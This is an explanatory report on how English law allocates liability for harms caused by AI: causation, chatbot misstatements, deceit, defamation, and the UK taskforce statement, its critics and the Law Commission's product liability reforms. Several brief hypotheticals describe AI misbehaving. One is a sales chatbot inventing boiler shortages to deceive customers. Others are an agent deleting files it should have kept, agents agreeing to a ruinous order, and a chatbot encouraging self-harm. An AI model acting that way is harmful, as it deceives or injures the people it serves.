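The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused it, so under the ordinary test no employer would have been liable. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. According to Mandagere, the drafters suggest that the "black box" nature of AI might likewise lead a court to "approach causation in a different way".

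According to A&O Shearman, no court has applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, although some argue that it should apply more widely. The argument for confining it to personal injury is that the judges made a narrow exception to avoid a particular injustice, and that any extension would make some defendants pay for losses they probably did not cause. A trader who lost money because an AI tool got the price of copper wrong could perhaps have bargained for a guarantee. If he could use *Fairchild*, so could many other businesses with losses that are hard to explain.

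Carol's claim is for personal injury, but she might not succeed either. The workers in *Fairchild* knew that asbestos had made them ill and that their employers had been careless with it. Carol may not know whether carelessness contributed to the tool's mistake, because carefully made tools also miss tumours. And if experts can find out by re-running the system, proof isn't impossible for her as it was for the workers. *Fairchild* shows that judges can change the rules on causation when the ordinary ones produce serious injustice, but it is weak evidence that they will do so for AI.

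### Can the AI itself break the chain?

In what lawyers call legal causation, a later event can break the chain between a careless act and a loss. A criminal's deliberate misuse of AI will usually break the chain, just as a stabbing usually breaks the chain between the knife maker and the victim's injury. Victims may still want to sue the developer, because the criminal may be impossible to identify or beyond the reach of the courts.

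Liability is harder to determine when the AI does something unexpected by itself. The draft considered whether a system that learned a new behaviour might count as an intervening event, as an extreme natural event can. According to HSF Kramer, the draft said courts would be slow to accept this because policy favours holding some person responsible. The final statement says developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). Much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is and how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it.

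Mandagere explains that the drafters compare an autonomous AI to a child. If an adult leaves a loaded gun within a child's reach and the child fires it, the child's choice does not usually relieve the adult of liability. But English law doesn't make parents liable for everything their children do, and a claimant must still show that the adult was careless. The same should be true of a developer sued in negligence, however strong the words "highly likely" sound.

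Pinsent Masons infers that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That seems right only up to a point, because greater autonomy can also make the system's behaviour harder to foresee. But what must be foreseeable is harm "of the kind" that occurred, so a developer that knows its system sometimes deletes files it should have kept can't escape liability just because nobody foresaw which files it would delete.

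The statement is less confident about AI agents, which take a broad task from a user and carry out the steps with little further help. According to A&O Shearman, it acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable without developing the existing law of tort. Systems made up of several agents can be especially unpredictable. For example, a factory's purchasing agent might negotiate with sales agents built by other companies and agree to a ruinous order, even though each agent had passed its own tests. A careful developer might not have built any of them differently. This is a large concession, because businesses are already giving work to agents and the statement's main conclusion is that existing law can cope.

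### Whose words are a chatbot's?

AI can cause loss by giving people false information. Suppose a company called Ember makes boilers and runs a chatbot on its website. Dan, a landlord, asks whether a second-hand Ember boiler will work safely with the flue in his flat. The chatbot tells him it will. He buys the boiler from a neighbour and pays a fitter £2,000 to install it, then discovers that the answer was wrong and has to pay for the work again.

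Dan has no contract with Ember, so he would have to sue for negligent misstatement. Because English law imposes no general duty to avoid careless statements, he must show that Ember took on responsibility for the advice, that the advice was careless, and that he reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him. The draft accepted that a company can owe a duty of care to a group, such as visitors to its website, without knowing who they are or what the chatbot told them. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is much less likely to owe this duty if it doesn't know what the user wants the answer for.

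Dan must also show that the chatbot's answer was Ember's statement. No English case has decided whether AI can make a statement on a company's behalf. The drafters look at how the company presents the chatbot. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a business may represent that everything on its website, including the chatbot, has its authority. A court would then probably treat the chatbot's answers as the business's own. A business can also adopt an answer, such as when an Ember employee pastes it into an email and tells Dan that it's correct. But someone who passes on output as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about its contents, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

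The draft cited *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian decision against the airline. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held, in words quoted by Robolawyer, that it made no difference "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". This would help Dan, but a small claims tribunal in British Columbia doesn't bind English judges, and the draft did not assume that they would agree.

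Even if the chatbot's answer counts as Ember's, it was not necessarily careless. Nobody at Ember chose the words, so the drafters look for careless human decisions about design, testing and deployment. Dan has a good case if Ember never tested the chatbot on questions about flues, but he may lose if Ember tested it thoroughly and he hit a rare error. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) took the draft to mean that most such cases would lead to negligence claims against the AI's developers. The final statement focuses more on the business that uses the chatbot.

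Dan would have had a stronger claim if he had bought the boiler from Ember because of something the chatbot told him. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, Ember would then have had to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. It isn't obvious how a company would prove that about a statement nobody there had read.

### What a disclaimer achieves

Ember might display a notice saying that its chatbot is AI, that it makes mistakes and that nobody checks its answers. A court would then be less likely to treat the answers as Ember's own, and Dan would have less reason to rely on them.

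But the notice would not settle the matter. A&O Shearman points out that the company may still be making implied claims about how it developed and tested the chatbot, or about how accurate it is. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that a provider advertising an "intelligent assistant" arguably takes on a duty to give information as good as a human secretary's. If Ember closed its telephone helpline and sent every customer to the chatbot, it would presumably struggle to argue that nobody should have trusted the chatbot. Legislation on unfair terms and notices may also limit what Ember can exclude.

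### Can a company lie through a chatbot?

Deceit is the tort of deliberately or recklessly misleading someone. The defendant must make a false statement without believing it and intend the claimant to believe it, and the claimant must do so. Software has no state of mind in law, so the claimant must find a person who had the required state of mind. Dan can't, because everyone at Ember honestly thought the chatbot gave good advice about flues.

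But suppose Ember's sales manager instructs the chatbot to tell landlords that spare parts for older boilers are about to run out. She doesn't know whether this is true and doesn't care. Dan believes it and buys a new boiler. The manager never saw the conversation, but she decided what the chatbot would tell him and wanted him to act on it. The drafters' approach would allow his claim. A&O Shearman explains that a human need not review each output if people were sufficiently involved in setting the chatbot's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it.

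Knowing that chatbots sometimes make mistakes is probably not enough for fraud, or almost every company that runs one would be at risk of a claim. The case is harder if a manager only tells the chatbot to sell as many boilers as possible and it starts inventing shortages. She may only be careless at first, but she is much closer to deceit if customers complain and she leaves it running because sales are up. A disclaimer would not protect Ember, because English law does not let a company exclude liability for its own fraud.

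### Who published the libel?

Dan also asks the chatbot to recommend a fitter. It tells him, falsely, that a local fitter called Erin has lost her gas registration for fraud. Erin may have a claim in defamation, the tort that protects reputation, but only against someone who published the statement. *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, November 2025) reported that no UK court had yet given judgment in a defamation claim about AI-generated content.

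The draft divided publishers into primary ones, who create defamatory material, and secondary ones, who spread material created by others and have some statutory protection. It was unclear whether a developer creates what an autonomous system writes. The final statement instead asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication, which Mishcon de Reya calls perhaps its most significant change from the draft. A person is more likely to have done so if they reviewed the output beforehand, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

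A news site that posts AI-written articles would therefore be easy to treat as a publisher. Ember's position is less clear. Its chatbot answers one customer at a time, but Ember put it there to answer the public. A foundation model developer that only licensed its model is further removed, but Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say it might still count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. That could matter if Erin complained to the developer and it did nothing.

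Anyone who reviews a chatbot's output before publication is liable as an editor, but not reviewing it is also risky for a company. Whittaker notes that several common defences won't be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed, presumably because some of them, such as honest opinion, depend on what the defendant believed. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 is also a poor fit, because it protects website operators from claims over what other people post, and it is unclear who, if anyone, "posted" a chatbot's answer.

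Erin must also show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks this may be difficult if only a few users saw the output and knew it might be wrong. In that American case, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. Erin would probably lose too if Ember's chatbot made the false statement only to Dan, below a clear warning. She would have a much better case if the chatbot had told every landlord in town the same thing, but she would need Ember's chat logs to prove it.

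## What did respondents and critics say, and does the law need to change?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consulted the public on its draft from 14 January to 13 February 2026, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, and held a virtual event on 27 January. It asked respondents whether the draft covered the right subjects in a useful way, whether its definition of AI was appropriate, and whether they had other comments on its approach or conclusions. It did not ask whether the law should change, but some of those who commented wanted change.

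### The personal injury lawyers' response

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members represent injured people, responded in February. Although its members benefit when claims are easier to win, they also know what bringing one involves. APIL welcomed the draft but listed many problems with it.

APIL's main concern was causation. The draft said that the law "may well recognise" difficulties with evidence and treat causation differently, but that it "remains to be seen" whether this would happen for AI. APIL replied that this uncertainty could itself stop people from suing. Many of the firms that would take such cases work on a no-win, no-fee basis, so the risk to them would be very large and an injured person might not find a lawyer. Carol's solicitors might have to pay an expert to re-run the scan-reading tool before they knew whether she had a case.

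APIL asked for "clear judicial direction" on causation, which no legal statement can give. It also warned against treating behaviour that an AI system has learned for itself as an event that breaks the chain of causation, because the victim might then have nobody to sue. The final statement's "highly likely" wording on autonomous AI partly meets this concern.

APIL called the draft misleading on defective products. In the draft's example, a smart fridge catches fire and burns down a house, and the owner only has to show that the fridge was defective, whether the AI or a faulty capacitor started the fire. APIL objected that the manufacturer might blame the AI chip and leave the owner to pursue a chip maker abroad. The draft seems right on this point, because under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 the maker of a finished product is also liable for defects in its components.

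In APIL's other, more troubling version of the example, the fridge was safe when the owner bought it, but a later software update makes it overheat. The Act gives the manufacturer a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The owner still has the burnt fridge but probably can't examine the software. The Act's "long-stop" also ends claims ten years after supply, and APIL asked whether an update would restart the ten years.

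The association thought the example of a radiologist who negligently fails to use AI was too simple. It said not using a cutting-edge tool is unlikely to be negligent. Before a tool becomes the required standard, clinical guidelines and bodies such as the medical royal colleges will have recommended it, and large studies will have shown its benefit. This reasoning fits the *Bolam* test well and gives doctors a more usable guide than the example alone.

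APIL also pointed out that the draft did not mention the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which introduced strict liability for self-driving vehicles. So Parliament had already decided that negligence was not enough for one kind of AI. But the Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed, and APIL said the government had not listed any. APIL wanted the Act to cover every vehicle with automated driving features, whether or not they were in use at the time of a crash.

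Its other suggestions included specialist judges for AI cases and guidance on group claims. It asked who would be liable if a mental health chatbot encouraged a user to harm themselves or others. It also worried that people without lawyers might be persuaded by AI to bring hopeless claims and then have to pay the other side's costs.

### Solicitors and other readers of the draft

The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, supported the project but wanted more from it. *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* (Cross, 2026) quotes the Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery: "It needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm". Jeffery also asked for clearer guidance on how professional standards change when practitioners use AI, and on the risks of using it in the justice system. The drafters could provide guidance, but they could not make causation easier to prove because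 that would mean changing the law.

Others were more satisfied. Robolawyer, whose author attended the January event, thought the draft did "a pretty good job" of explaining who would be liable. Mishcon de Reya called the draft's view of English law optimistic, but noted that the drafters had identified conceptual and practical challenges.

### What changed in the final statement

The main conclusions stayed the same. The drafters added passages on vicarious liability, non-delegable duties and material contribution to damage, rewrote the discussion of defamation, and paid more attention to businesses that run chatbots.

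It is hard to trace any of these changes to a particular response. *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*, from 5RB, the chambers of one of the drafters, reports that responses informed the final version but does not link particular responses to particular changes. APIL had asked for more on causation, and the drafters did add something on material contribution. That doctrine helps when several parties were careless, but APIL was mostly worried about claimants who can't find out whether anyone was careless.

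### Can judges do the job case by case?

In a passage quoted by Enyo Law, the drafters describe English law as a "well-developed flexible common law system" that has often coped with disruptive technology. Much legal history supports them. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after finding a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue under. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the eventual consumers of its product, and much of modern negligence law grew out of that decision. Judges made this rule without a statute and could adjust it in later cases, which is an advantage when a technology changes faster than Parliament can legislate.

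The same history also supports the critics. Consumers could sue manufacturers from 1932, but they still had to prove carelessness inside a factory they had never seen. Parliament eventually gave them strict liability in the 1987 Act, which implemented a European directive. The Law Commission's *Product liability* explains that the Act was meant to offer a more straightforward route to compensation where one side may know far more than the other about how a product works. AI seems to be a clear case of that imbalance, and a duty of care that is clear in principle may do little to help a patient who can't see the test results.

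Another problem with relying on judges to develop the law is that somebody has to bring them cases. The insurer in the first bitcoin case could afford to go to court. If APIL is right that firms will avoid uncertain AI claims, fewer claims will reach a judge, and the uncertainty will last longer. Many of the claims that do start will settle, and a settlement creates no precedent.

### Passing liability down the chain

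Parliament's strongest criticism concerns contracts. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and may be badly placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee thinks that whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so.

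The taskforce treats such contracts as normal. The committee has a point, although these contracts harm victims less than the criticism might suggest. A contract between a developer and a hospital trust can't take away Carol's right to sue either of them, because she never signed it. But it can determine who ends up paying. If the trust has agreed to bear every loss, the developer has less reason to fix a tool that misses faint tumours. The trust might have accepted that risk in return for a lower price, but only if it knew enough to judge the risk and had the bargaining power to refuse.

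The committee took evidence for about a year on a subject much wider than compensation. Its main concerns included discrimination and privacy, while the taskforce's statement leaves out data protection. The two documents therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. A lawyer could accept every conclusion in the statement and still agree with the committee that many people will never learn that AI affected them.

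In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee calls for a new AI Bill that would require everyone in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for those who have more influence or create graver risks. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and a single regulator could punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, adds that anyone deploying a system with significant effects on people would have to disclose it and explain its purpose.

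Disclosure might help Carol most, because she may not know that software read her scan. The other duties aim to prevent harm, and a fine paid to a regulator would not compensate her. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, is closer to the taskforce's subject. It lists "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and suggests that AI developers may need a statutory duty to prevent harm.

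### What the government has done

Ministers missed the 14 November deadline to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the group posted on 1 December. Rijo notes that the government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models.

The Budget of 28 October contained one relevant pledge, to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). If criminals used AI to break into a hospital through badly made software, a change in the law might give the hospital or its patients a claim against the software's supplier. But the pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and the government has not said whether it is considering civil claims.

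The government's 1 December strategy for promoting English law is aimed mainly at companies, which can choose the law that governs their contracts, as Carol could not. Attracting companies can conflict with protecting their customers. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts strike out some unreasonable terms that limit a company's liability, but its main controls do not apply when English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it. Foreign AI companies may find English law attractive partly because it lets them pass risk to their customers.

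### The Law Commission's plan for software

The most detailed proposals for reform come from the Law Commission. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) set the scope of the review, and the first question was whether the 1987 Act's definition of "product" should cover software. Freshfields reports that the Commission had already warned of possible "liability gaps". The Commission's public consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027.

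The Law Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however the customer receives them. Carol could then sue the tool's producer without proving carelessness, even if the hospital ran the tool over the internet. The developer could not rely on its contract with the trust to avoid liability, because the Act already prevents producers from excluding liability to an injured person. If a foundation model counted as a component of the tool, she might also have a claim against that model's developer, whom she would struggle to sue in negligence.

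She would still have to show that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and one missed tumour would not prove that. The High Court dealt with a similar difficulty in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), where patients sued over metal hip implants that had shed debris into their bodies. They lost, partly because the implants' natural tendency to shed debris was not in itself a defect.

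The Law Commission therefore proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". A court would assume that the product was defective unless the producer proved otherwise. It also proposes a "risk-sharing mechanism" for such cases. The presumption addresses APIL's complaint about hidden software fairly directly, but a lot would depend on how courts interpreted "exceptional". If Carol's experts could test the tool by re-running it, the developer might argue that proving a defect would be expensive but not exceptionally difficult.

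Several other proposals match APIL's concerns. The long-stop would restart after a producer substantially modified a product, though presumably not after a routine bug fix. It would last 25 years where harm takes a long time to appear. Online marketplaces and the UK representatives of foreign manufacturers could become liable, which would help claimants when the manufacturer is overseas. The Law Commission also has a separate project on consumer class actions, which is still at an early stage.

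The table applies the product liability proposals to some of the losses discussed so far, and to two new ones.

| Loss | Under the 1987 Act now | Under the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Carol's injury, where the hospital ran the tool over the internet | Probably no claim | A claim if the tool was defective |
| A house fire after an update makes a smart fridge overheat | The maker can argue that the fridge was safe when sold | Clearer rules on liability after a substantial modification |
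| Psychiatric illness caused by a chatbot | Probably no claim, because the chatbot is software | A possible claim, under new rules for psychiatric harm |
| Family photographs deleted by a faulty AI agent | No claim | Compensation for destroyed data |
| Dan's wasted £2,000, or the copper trader's losses | No claim | Still no claim |
| The damage to Erin's reputation | No claim | Still no claim |

The last two rows cover a large share of the losses businesses fear from AI, including those caused by bad advice, wrong forecasts and false statements. Claimants would still rely on contract, negligence and defamation for those losses, so the taskforce's statement would stay important after the reform. The Law Commission would also keep the Act's defences, with updates for digital products. One protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal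 the defect. AI developers would probably rely on it often, because even experts can struggle to predict how a model will behave.

The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass an Act. The Commission's recommendations on digital assets became law about two and a half years after it published them. At that pace, the new product rules would become law in 2030.

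### How the European Union's rules differ

The EU has already made many of the changes that the Law Commission is considering. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including updates and AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date, as Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains. British companies that sell AI products in the EU will therefore face strict liability there well before they do at home.

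According to CMS, the directive also provides for the disclosure of documents and allows courts to presume a defect in certain circumstances. Freshfields says some of the directive's presumptions can also help a claimant prove causation. That would help with Carol's other problem, showing that a better tool would have found her tumour.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed going further with a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which correspond roughly to negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People in the EU whose losses fall outside the product rules must therefore rely mostly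 on their own country's law of fault.
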